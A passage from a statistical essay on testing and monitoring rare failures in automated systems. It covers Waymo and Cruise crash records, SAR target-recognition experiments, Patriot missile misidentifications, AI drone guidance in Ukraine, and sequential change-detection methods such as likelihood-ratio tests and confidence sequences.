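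- In August 2026 in Dallas, a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The Dallas crash happened after the June cut-off and outside the five areas. That leaves two fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles, with one death in each. Depending on which events an analyst counts, the formula for rare events gives these one-sided 95% ceilings:

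| Events counted | Ceiling per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 (fatal crashes judged to be Waymo's fault) | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 (fatal crashes involving a Waymo) | 2.32 |

Waymo's two events are vehicle involvements in fatal crashes, so the human rate used for comparison must count them too. The often-quoted American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles counts deaths, on all kinds of road. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death and one fatal crash, but two vehicle involvements. Teoh and colleagues found that human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles on ordinary roads in four of Waymo's areas, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles.

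Waymo's ceiling of 2.32 is slightly above the human rate, so the record narrowly fails to show, at 95% confidence, that its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes. At the human rate, we would expect about six involvements over this distance, with a 6% chance of two or fewer. The best estimate for Waymo, 0.74 per 100 million miles, is a third of the human rate. But the human figure is a rough benchmark, not adjusted for Waymo's mix of cities or its preference for dense streets, and a modest change in it could change whether the result reaches 95% confidence.

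Comparing the zero in the first row with 2.2 would be wrong, because the human figure includes drivers who were not at fault. If half the human drivers in fatal crashes were at fault, the human rate of at-fault fatal crashes would be 1.1 per 100 million miles. Waymo's upper bound for zero events is about the same, so that comparison would also be inconclusive.

With two events, about 14 million more miles without a fatal crash would bring the ceiling below 2.2. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026, so its fleet could cover that distance in less than a month. However, an analyst who kept checking the record and announced a result as soon as it passed would make the stopping error described earlier for zero-failure tests. If the comparison included Dallas, there would be three events, and the fleet would need about 350 million miles in total.

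The record is also evidence about whether few injuries imply few deaths. Waymo had two fatal crashes, or one for every 92 injury crashes. For human drivers, the ratio is about one in 69 among police-reported crashes, or one in 100 after the correction for unreported injuries. These figures show no sign that Waymo's injury crashes are unusually deadly, but with only two fatal crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from one in 25 to one in 750.

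### Hazards hidden by a good average

A low overall crash rate can hide repeated failures in one situation, such as the known problem of Waymo's cars driving past stopped school buses. In an invented example, a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and wrongly passes one in ten. Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would wrongly pass about 2,700 buses. If one pass in 1,000 injured a child, there would be about three more injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would barely change, from 82.1% to 81.8%. To bound this hazard, a tester has to count encounters with stopped school buses instead of miles. About 3,000 independent encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars wrongly pass at most one stopped bus in 1,000.

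The average leaves out freeways. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service because of problems with construction zones, which crash rates on ordinary streets could not have revealed. Later that year California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after a string of incidents, and the company said it was suspending freeway driving everywhere, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*.

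Understanding AI describes an earlier freeway failure, in October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it, but a fifth collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, but its comparison with human drivers excludes such a crash both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo. Excluding crashes without contact is fair, since police data treat human drivers the same way, but it means the benchmark cannot measure how often a robotaxi that stops in a dangerous place causes other people to crash.

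NHTSA's documents record other specific hazards. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane that they could not safely cross. In dry cities, cars with this defect could drive millions of miles without it causing an injury. NHTSA (2026) also opened an investigation after a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school on 23 January 2026. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before the impact, faster than a human could have done. According to Understanding AI, the crash happened during the school's drop-off time, 40 feet outside a zone with a limit of 15 miles per hour, so a careful driver might already have been going more slowly. The crash rate can't show whether a careful driver would have been. Whatever the investigation finds, Waymo's total of seven pedestrian injury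 crashes, compared with 93 expected, remains a very good result.

### Operators without a published mileage

These rates apply only to Waymo. American operators have to report crashes but not miles, and Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for any other company. Understanding AI found five injury crashes reported by Zoox, another robotaxi operator, from August 2025 to mid-March 2026, including crashes with a safety driver on board. Zoox's rate would be five per million miles, above Waymo's human benchmark, if its cars had driven one million miles, but 0.5 per million, far below the benchmark, if they had driven ten million.

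Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March, but it redacts the descriptions, so outsiders can't tell what happened. In China, the operator Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but the government publishes no crash data. In April 2026, Apollo Go's cars suddenly stopped across the city of Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Such an outage violates the assumption that miles are independent, because one fault can affect a whole fleet at once.

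Jang compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so the method doesn't need mileage. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller. The method can include every operator, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes less often, because a company with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. The results also represent the industry unevenly, since 79% of the driverless crashes in the main comparison were Waymo's.

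Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was once Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that Cruise had about 60 crashes per million miles over its first 727,000 or so driverless miles there, compared with 14 for Waymo and 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Minor crashes are frequent enough that even this short record showed that Cruise crashed more often than Waymo, but it provided very little evidence about rare, severe crashes. By the rule of three, 727,000 miles without a fatal crash are consistent with a fatal crash rate of up to 410 per 100 million miles, nearly 190 times the human rate.

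In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise braked hard but ended up on top of her. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a sensible response to a collision, but it was the wrong one in the unusual case of a person trapped under the car. A crash record could show how the car would behave in that situation only if it happened to include such a case.

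Cruise ended its driverless service that month. NHTSA later reached a consent order with Cruise because the company had not fully reported the crash. Operators supply the crash records, so a missing report can distort the record as much as missing mileage can, especially when the record is this short.

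## Target recognition in trials and in war

Armies publish nothing comparable to Waymo's crash record for software that recognises targets, and some of the evidence probably doesn't exist even in secret.

Images of the targets are scarce. Pedestrians and streetlights are easier to film from many angles than Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles, as the news site Defense One notes in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An army may have plenty of overhead pictures of a launcher but hardly any from the side, because nobody needed them. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images generated from real ones, but someone then has to show that these are realistic enough for the network.

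Live trials are difficult because an army must capture, buy or copy an enemy vehicle before it can test a recogniser on one. The trial then covers only that vehicle, in a few places, for a few days. In war, the enemy hides its vehicles and sets out decoys, and the attacker often cannot inspect the wreck to find out what it hit.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can check. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed how the Patriot air defence missile performed in Iraq in 2003, when it shot down two friendly aircraft, but the public can read only a short summary of the review.

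### How often an alarm is right

Soldiers can die if a recogniser misses a target such as an incoming missile, and a false identification can kill civilians or the army's own pilots. Developers can usually make one error less frequent by changing the score at which the recogniser raises an alarm, but this makes the other more frequent, so testers have to report both rates.

As in the earlier example of label shift, how far an operator can trust an alarm also depends on how many of the objects in view are targets. Let m be the share of targets among the objects seen, d the share of targets the recogniser detects, and f the share of all other objects that it wrongly flags. Then

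share of alarms that are right = dm / [dm + f(1 − m)].

The table applies this to two invented recognisers that both detect 90% of targets:

| Targets among the objects seen | Alarms that are right if f is 1 in 100 | Alarms that are right if f is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 8.3% |

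The last column describes a recogniser that just meets the claim of one error in 10,000 civilian encounters. On a test range where half the vehicles are targets, almost all its alarms are right. In a region where one vehicle in 10,000 is a target, more than half of its alarms are wrong, even though its error rate is the same. To make 99% of alarms right in that region, the error rate f would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million, and testers would need about 3.3 million civilian encounters without an error to show this with 95% confidence.

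The calculation holds only while d and f stay the same, and experiments with radar images show how much a recogniser's accuracy can change.

### Radar images from new places and angles

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path, and it works at night and through cloud. The main public test of vehicle recognition in such pictures has long been MSTAR, a dataset that two American military research agencies released in the late 1990s. It contains images of ten military vehicles. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17° below the horizontal and then has to name the vehicles in images taken at 15°.

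*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) repeated the test with a modern image network, which identified the vehicle correctly in 99.1% of 3,203 test images. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained the network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. It was still correct 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers had warned since 2004 that the same ground appears around each vehicle in both the training and the test images, so a network can recognise the ground instead of the vehicle.

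The 73.3% result shows that the background is enough to identify most of the vehicles, but it does not measure how much an ordinary network uses the background. Shaya cites a more direct earlier experiment, in which removing the background from a trained classifier's input images cut its accuracy from 98% to 33%. Part of that drop may have occurred because the blank surround was itself unfamiliar to the classifier.

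A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, covers 40 models of civilian cars, buses and trucks in five kinds of scene. The table gives Shaya's results on both datasets, using a separate network trained for each kind of input.

| Test | Images for training | Test images | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, angle changed by 2° | 3,671 | 3,203 | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
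| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 32,000 | 29,284 | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 19,584 | 77,791 | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

For the last row, the network was trained on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested on them in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Its accuracy was 96.8% on new images from the training scenes and 22.8% in the other scenes. Removing the background raised accuracy in the other scenes to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors, but most of the loss remained. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, shows that the same vehicle at the same angle produces a visibly different radar image in another scene.

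Training on more radar images did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, a network already trained on about 180,000 of them, reached only 16.8% in the new scenes, and the networks in the dataset's official comparison ranged from 12.9% to 33.6%.

The numbers of test images make these results look more precise than they are. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. The 77,791 images in the last row show the same 40 models in three scenes, so they are weak evidence of performance in a fourth. The 90.8% for familiar scenes is probably too high, because that test's random split puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets.

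Shaya also varied the viewing angle, using 230 images of each model for training and between 6,689 and 7,558 test images at each new angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Results for a 15° gap ranged from 37% to 73%. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

### Vehicles missing from the library

Armies compare radar images with libraries of known vehicles, which have gaps. Shaya simulated these gaps by giving 30 of the 40 models training images at the test angle and the other ten only images from a different angle. Shaya ran the exercise four times so that each model lacked test-angle images once.

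| Training angle of the missing models | Test angle | Accuracy when all 40 models are missing at the test angle | Accuracy for missing models when only ten are missing | Images of those ten that the network labelled as one of the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° | 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15° | 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Filling most of the library made the results worse for the models still missing. In the last row, 98% of the wrong answers named one of the 30 models with images at that angle. Shaya suggests that the network had learned to associate the look of images from that angle with those 30 models. The network still recognised those 30 with 69% to 86% accuracy, so an operator would have thought the system was working.

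All these vehicles were civilian, but a military library could have the same fault. If it had entries for tanks at a steep angle but for farm trucks only at a shallow one, the recogniser might classify a farm truck seen from a steep angle as a tank. Shaya proposes sending an image to an analyst whenever one of the candidate vehicles has no library entry near the image's angle. This check is easy because the collection angle is always known, but it can't help with a vehicle that is not in the library.

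Benchmarks cover an enemy's efforts to avoid recognition less well than they cover changes in viewing angle or vehicle variant. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes the usual harder versions of MSTAR, which include images from 30° and 45° and unfamiliar variants of the T72 tank and the BMP2 infantry fighting vehicle. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review, lists camouflage among the conditions that change a target's radar signature. The official ATRNet-STAR tests vary the scene, the angles, the radar band and the polarisation, but not camouflage, the enemy's simplest countermeasure. A good score on all of them would therefore not show that a system can recognise camouflaged targets.

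### The Air Force's "confidently wrong" algorithm

In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a similar failure in an experimental military system. At first, the system had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in images taken at a slant. The developers then switched to a different sensor, and the system had to find several missiles in images taken from almost directly above. According to Defense One, Simpson said the system was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90% of the time.

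Only this spoken account is public, and it leaves unclear whether 25% was the share of missiles the software found or the share of its detections that were right. The uncertainty in the figure also depends on the number of images. Five right answers out of 20 would give a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 49%, while 500 out of 2,000 would give 23% to 27%. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody outside the programme can tell which change caused the failure. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test.

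The case is still a useful warning about confidence scores. Having an analyst review low-confidence images would probably have caught few of this system's errors, because it assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. Simpson blamed the training data and not the algorithm, which is a fair diagnosis, but an army buying the system would have had the same problem either way.

### Patriot against Scuds in 1991

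The Patriot missile system classified radar tracks using rules that engineers wrote rather than machine learning. Government reviewers examined it closely after two wars, and their findings show how hard it is to measure a weapon's performance in combat, even when every launch is visible.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot missiles defended Saudi Arabia and Israel against Iraq's modified Scud missiles. On 15 February 1991, President Bush told workers at the Patriot factory that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they engaged. The Army later claimed success rates of over 80% in Saudi Arabia and over 50% in Israel. *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that the Army had lowered these figures to about 70% and 40% by April 1992. *Operation Desert Storm*, a September 1992 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found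 strong evidence of a destroyed warhead for only about 9% of engagements and weaker evidence for another 16%.

The GAO's 9% is the share of engagements with strong evidence that Patriot destroyed a warhead. Patriot could have destroyed others without leaving such evidence, so the true rate may have been well above 9%, but the Army had not collected the data needed to show that it was.

The Army's method tended to raise the success rate it reported. Davis (1992) explained in *Operation Desert Storm*, GAO testimony from that April, that a laboratory report behind the Army's claims counted a Scud warhead as destroyed unless somebody had found warhead damage on the ground, and some units had not looked. The survey relied on one engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and often reached the craters after people had filled them in. It covered about a third of the engagements there. Suppose there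 are 100 engagements, and inspectors search 33 of the impact areas and find warhead damage in ten. The success rate among the searched cases is about 70%, but counting all the unsearched cases as successes raises it to 90%.

Patriot's own data also did not reliably show whether it had destroyed a Scud. In *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a Congressional Research Service study, Hildreth (1992) explains that the operator's screen showed a "probable kill" when a Patriot exploded near the object it was tracking. But the Scuds broke up in flight, so that object might have been debris. Hildreth found credible data for every step from the Scud's launch to its destruction for at least one claimed kill, but not for the others.

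The evidence for the opposite view was also weak. An academic critic concluded from 140 television videos that Patriot had destroyed no warheads. Experts told GAO (1992) that such videos were an unreliable way to count hits and misses because of their poor image quality and lack of depth. The success rate remained unknown after two official inquiries.

According to the Army, all of Patriot's engineering tests against missiles before the Gulf War had succeeded. But engineers had designed the system for Soviet missiles flying at 5,200 to 5,900 feet per second, and Iraq's flew at 6,500 to 7,200. The Army changed the software for the higher speed within a week, before the first units left for the Gulf. Even with that change, the earlier successes provided little evidence of how the system would pick out a warhead among falling debris.

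Patriot also failed at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia on 25 February 1991, because an error in its tracking calculation grew the longer the computer ran. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense*, the battery had been running for more than 100 hours and looked for the incoming Scud in the wrong part of the sky. Nobody had expected crews to run the system continuously for so long. Even thousands of successful tests of a few hours each would not have revealed the danger, because the probability of failure depended on running time, which those tests held fixed. Israeli data had shown some loss of accuracy after eight hours, and the Army wrote a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

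### Patriot and friendly aircraft in 2003

By 2003 Patriot had improved and faced easier targets, Iraqi ballistic missiles that were relatively slow and did not break up in flight. The Defense Science Board reports that Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. Even if all nine were successes, the failure rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

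The worst errors in that war were false identifications. Late on 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Engineers had programmed the computer with very broad criteria to cover many such missiles from around the world. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria make the system less likely to miss an unfamiliar missile but more likely to mistake a descending aircraft for one.

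A separate safeguard was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an aircraft automatically answers a coded radio signal. The Tornado did not answer, and the inquiry concluded that its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The aircraft might still have answered a simpler, unencrypted signal, but the missile battery did not have the codes for it. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry believed that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

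Another Patriot later mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that war. Nine were against missiles and two (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

Patriot's error rate is much lower when each friendly flight counts as a demand. It wrongly engaged two of about 41,000 coalition flights, or one in 20,500, which is half the error rate in the hypothetical claim for a recogniser. With only two events, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about one in 6,500. Even at this rate, almost one engagement in five was wrong, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

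The number of flights is a crude measure of demand because some flights never came near a Patriot and others passed several. The Defense Science Board says Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The error rate per observation would then be roughly one in a million or lower, for the same two aircraft and three deaths. This system could therefore have met a requirement that specified only a low error rate per observation.

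Human operators were supposed to catch such errors, but the system worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained them to trust it. The Tornado appeared on their screen as a symbol for an incoming missile. The operators had little other information because most of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. A human check adds little protection if the person sees only the computer's conclusion.

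Hawley reports that a series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking. The developers did not fully correct this in later software, and the operators' training did not cover it. A more precise estimate of the error rate would have made little difference, since the errors already found had not been fully addressed.

### Machine vision in Ukraine

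Both sides in the war in Ukraine now use learned recognition in combat. A major reason is jamming, which cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot, so developers have added computer vision that can follow the target without the link. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's description of long-range drones that compare the landscape with stored satellite images when satellite navigation fails. Near the target, they switch to autonomous control and search the video for military equipment.

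People usually still choose what to attack. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision to a human operator. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Tyuvik, a light Russian attack drone, strikes by itself after an operator has picked the target, according to its developers. These descriptions come from the makers, and outsiders cannot easily check how crews use the drones at the front.

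Two figures suggest that guidance software makes drones much more likely to hit their targets, but neither is an independent count. The head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells such software, told The Kyiv Independent that one brigade using its products had raised its hit rate from 20% to 80%, though he called the results preliminary. Breaking Defense (2025) reports an analyst's estimate that drones with such guidance are three or four times as likely to hit as ordinary ones.

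The size of the improvement depends on the starting point. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to between 30% and 50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. An 80% hit rate would be 1.6 to 2.7 times those figures, not four times. The brigade's crews, targets and weather may also have changed between the two measurements.

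Even an accurate hit rate would not show how well the software recognises targets. If jamming used to cut the link on most flights, the hit rate could have improved entirely because the drone now keeps following whatever the pilot selected. If the pilot selected a civilian van, hitting it would count as a success. To estimate false identifications, someone has to establish what each drone hit and what else it could have chosen.

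Figures for air defence have the same limits. Varenikova (2026), in a New York Times report, says that Ukrainian interceptors have made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November. That shows the method can work in combat, but we can't calculate a success rate without the number of attempts. Fifty hits could have come from 60 attempts or from 500. The task is also easier than finding a truck in a town, since the software takes over only for the last part of the flight, when the Shahed is probably the only object nearby.

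Countermeasures work against the tracking as well as the radio link. Simple tracking software locks on to a patch of pixels and can lose it when a vehicle drives through a shadow or under trees. The Fourth Law says its newer networks recognise the vehicle itself and can keep following it. A soldier or driver who knows that the simpler software has this weakness can stay near trees, so results from open ground may not last.

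Armies have long built dummy guns and vehicles, which complicate combat statistics. A drone that destroys a wooden howitzer has hit the object its operator chose, but in a test of recognition this is a false identification. Dummies can be easier to hit than real equipment because they often stand in plain view and don't drive away. If a count doesn't separate the two, the hit rate can rise because the other side is putting out more dummies. Video from the drone may not show whether the target was real, because it ends on impact.

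AI targeting in Ukraine is changing quickly. Ukraine began to deploy human-piloted interceptors in August 2025 and was making AI-assisted interceptions by November. The analyst cited by Breaking Defense estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, up from about 0.5% before. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that both sides had the technology but did not yet use it widely. The Australian Army Research Centre observes that systematic efforts to learn from Ukraine's drones have not kept up with operations.

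If developers changed the software every three months, testers would need about 330 error-free, labelled encounters a day to support the one-in-10,000 claim for each version before replacing it. Showing an error rate below 1% is more realistic, because it takes only 299 error-free encounters. Testers would collect those in less than a day at that pace, and a brigade could perhaps do so in a few weeks. But the result would apply only to the vehicles, dummies and hiding places the enemy used in those weeks.

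### Would a certificate have covered Minab?

An outdated database entry reportedly led to the Minab school strike. Even a valid certificate for an image recogniser would not have covered that error.

The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's account of the unpublished Pentagon inquiry, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, drawing on the same account, adds that some staff expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes the system, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If Palantir is right, those staff relied on a function that nobody had promised and that had no failure probability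 to certify.

A relevant certificate would have to treat each target record as a demand, and count a failure when the record no longer describes the site. Staff could draw records at random and compare them with recent images. If they checked 299 records and found none out of date, they could say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of a very long list was out of date. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and 1% of 1,000 would be ten wrong targets. Showing a rate of at most one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 checks, so for a list of about 1,000 targets it would be better to check every record.

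Software could do some of the checking of target records. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. If, for example, one record in 1,000 were wrong and the software flagged it along with 5% of the correct ones, staff would review about 51 records to find the one error. That review would be worth doing to avoid a strike on a school. Testers would still have to measure how many outdated records the software misses, using records whose status they already know. The warning would also have to reach the database that targeting staff use, since the analyst's correct observation in 2019 never did.

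## Watching for change after approval

Tests before approval measure how a system performs under the conditions at the time. Owners could use a worst-case bound to limit in advance how much a later change could matter, but they can seldom justify a useful one. They can instead keep collecting evidence while the system is in service and act when that evidence changes.

### What the owner can observe

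| Signal | Example | Does it need the true answer? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed failures | Inspectors find that a destroyed vehicle was civilian | Yes | Failures that nobody investigates |
| Near misses | A car brakes hard for a pedestrian it detected late | Partly, since someone must establish that there was a danger | Failures that come without warning |
| Disagreement between sensors | Radar detects an object and the camera does not | No, but it does not show which sensor is wrong | Errors that both sensors make together |
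| Changes in the inputs | Images become darker, or trucks more common | No | New errors on familiar-looking inputs |

Confirmed failures are the only direct evidence about the failure probability, and they are the hardest to collect, especially after a strike.

### A test that stays valid after every demand

Suppose an army approved a recogniser with a failure probability of one in 10,000 and wants an alarm if it rises to one in 1,000. The sequential likelihood-ratio test keeps a score that starts at 1. After each demand, the owner multiplies the score by the probability of the outcome at the higher rate, divided by its probability at the lower rate. A failure multiplies the score by 0.001/0.0001, or 10, and a success by 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.9991. After n demands with x failures, the score is

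L = 10^x × (0.999/0.9999)^(n − x).

The owner raises the alarm when L reaches 100. If the failure probability is still one in 10,000, the average multiplier is

0.0001 × 10 + 0.9999 × (0.999/0.9999) = 0.001 + 0.999 = 1.

The score therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Its expected value stays at 1, whatever rule the gambler uses to decide when to stop. If the score had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, a gambler who stopped at that moment would have more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

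This result is Ville's inequality, and statisticians call such a score a test martingale. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain that the evidence stays valid even if people check it after every observation and stop for any reason. Ordinary tests lack this property. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) repeatedly applied an ordinary bound with a 10% error rate as data arrived, and its false-alarm rate soon exceeded 10%.

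The guarantee requires that the chance of failure on each demand, given everything before it, be at most one in 10,000. The demands don't have to be fully independent, but video frames break even this weaker condition because the same glare can cause failures in consecutive frames. Three such failures in a row would raise the score almost a thousandfold.

### How many failures come before the alarm

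Once the failure probability has risen to one in 1,000, each demand adds on average

0.001 × ln 10 + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0014

to the logarithm of the score. The alarm needs ln 100, or about 4.6, so by the usual approximation it takes about 3,300 demands and three failures. The approximation ignores the fact that the score usually jumps past 100 instead of landing on it. Allowing for this, the average is nearly 4,000 demands and four failures.

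If every failure kills someone, the test detects the change after three or four deaths. The alarm can never come before the first death, because only a failure raises the score. It almost never comes before the third, because two failures multiply the score by 100 and any success reduces it.

The owner could instead stop using the recogniser after the first death. That death would come 1,000 demands after the rise on average, but there would also be a first death after 10,000 demands on average if the recogniser had not changed. One death is therefore weak statistical evidence of a change. It may still be a good reason to stop and investigate, because an investigation can find a cause that counting deaths would not reveal.

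Smaller rises take much longer to detect. A test designed to detect a doubling of the failure rate, from one in 10,000 demands to two, needs about 119,000 demands and 24 failures. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the expected delay is longer when the average loss rises less.

Monitoring near misses can shorten the delay. Suppose they are 100 times as common as failures and rise in the same proportion, from one in 100 demands to one in ten. By the same approximation, the alarm then takes about 32 demands, with a 3% chance of a real failure in that time. As with injuries and deaths on the road, this works only if the two rates rise together. A new decoy could cause failures without increasing near misses.

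The test is also slow if the change comes late, because the score falls while the system works well. After 10,000 normal demands, a typical score is about 0.001, and detecting the same rise then takes about 8,000 demands. CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control, avoids this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The average delay is then at most about 3,400 demands. But the owner loses the 1% lifetime limit on false alarms and can expect one about every 380,000 demands.

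### Late and missing answers

All these figures assume that the owner learns the true answer at once. If a recogniser handles 100 encounters a day and investigations take 60 days, it will handle another 6,000 encounters before the decisive result arrives. At the higher failure rate, it will fail in about six of them.

Leaving encounters uninvestigated delays the alarm further. If investigators check a random tenth of the encounters, the test takes about 33,000 encounters, during which the recogniser fails 33 times and investigators confirm three of them. Random checks leave the measured failure rate unbiased, but armies are more likely to investigate where they control the ground or where somebody complains, and the failure rate there may differ from the rate elsewhere.

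Counting every unexamined strike as a success is worse. If only half the failures are discovered, the alarm takes about 18,000 demands to go off instead of 3,300. If less than about 39% are discovered, the score tends to fall even though the failure rate has risen tenfold, and the alarm may never go off. An owner who knew the share of failures discovered could correct for it by lowering both rates in the test, but would have to count the hidden failures to find that share.

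### Confidence sequences

The likelihood-ratio test detects a change but does not estimate the current failure rate. A confidence sequence estimates that rate by giving a new range after every demand. With a 95% sequence, the chance that any of these ranges excludes the true value is at most 5%. One way to build the sequence is to keep a separate score against each possible failure rate and exclude the rates whose scores have reached 20.

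This protection requires more data. After 30,000 demands without a failure, the ordinary 95% ceiling on the failure rate is one in 10,000. A simple confidence sequence, with bets spread evenly over all possible failure rates, gives a ceiling of 4.4 in 10,000 and would need about 150,000 failure-free demands to reach one in 10,000. Betting everything on a perfect record would need only 30,000, but the first failure would permanently reduce the score to zero, and Ramdas and colleagues warn against such bets. Betting half on a perfect record and spreading the rest evenly needs about 37,000 failure-free demands to reach the same ceiling.

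Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. They calculate an upper bound on the error rate before deployment and keep updating a lower bound on the error rate in service. An alarm goes off only if the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The method allows almost any kind of shift. It needs true answers for at least some demands, but these may arrive late.

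In one experiment, a small network was trained on clean handwritten digits and then tested on distorted ones. A rise in errors counted as harmful if it exceeded ten percentage points. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently caused such a rise, although to a person this is arguably the mildest distortion. In another experiment, on photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently set off the alarm.

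These tolerances are far too large for rare failures. With a tolerance of five points, a rise from one error in 10,000 to one in 20 would not count as harmful. When conditions drift, the method also tracks the average error since deployment, so a long good record can hide a recent change. After 100,000 demands at one failure in 10,000, a tenfold rise in the failure rate would have to last 12,500 demands before the average doubled.

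### Conformal tests and adaptive prediction sets

Conformal tests check for any change in the data, harmful or not. They test exchangeability, which means that every order of the observations is equally likely. Each new observation's p-value is the share of observations so far that look at least as strange. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If unfamiliar inputs start to arrive, small p-values become more common.

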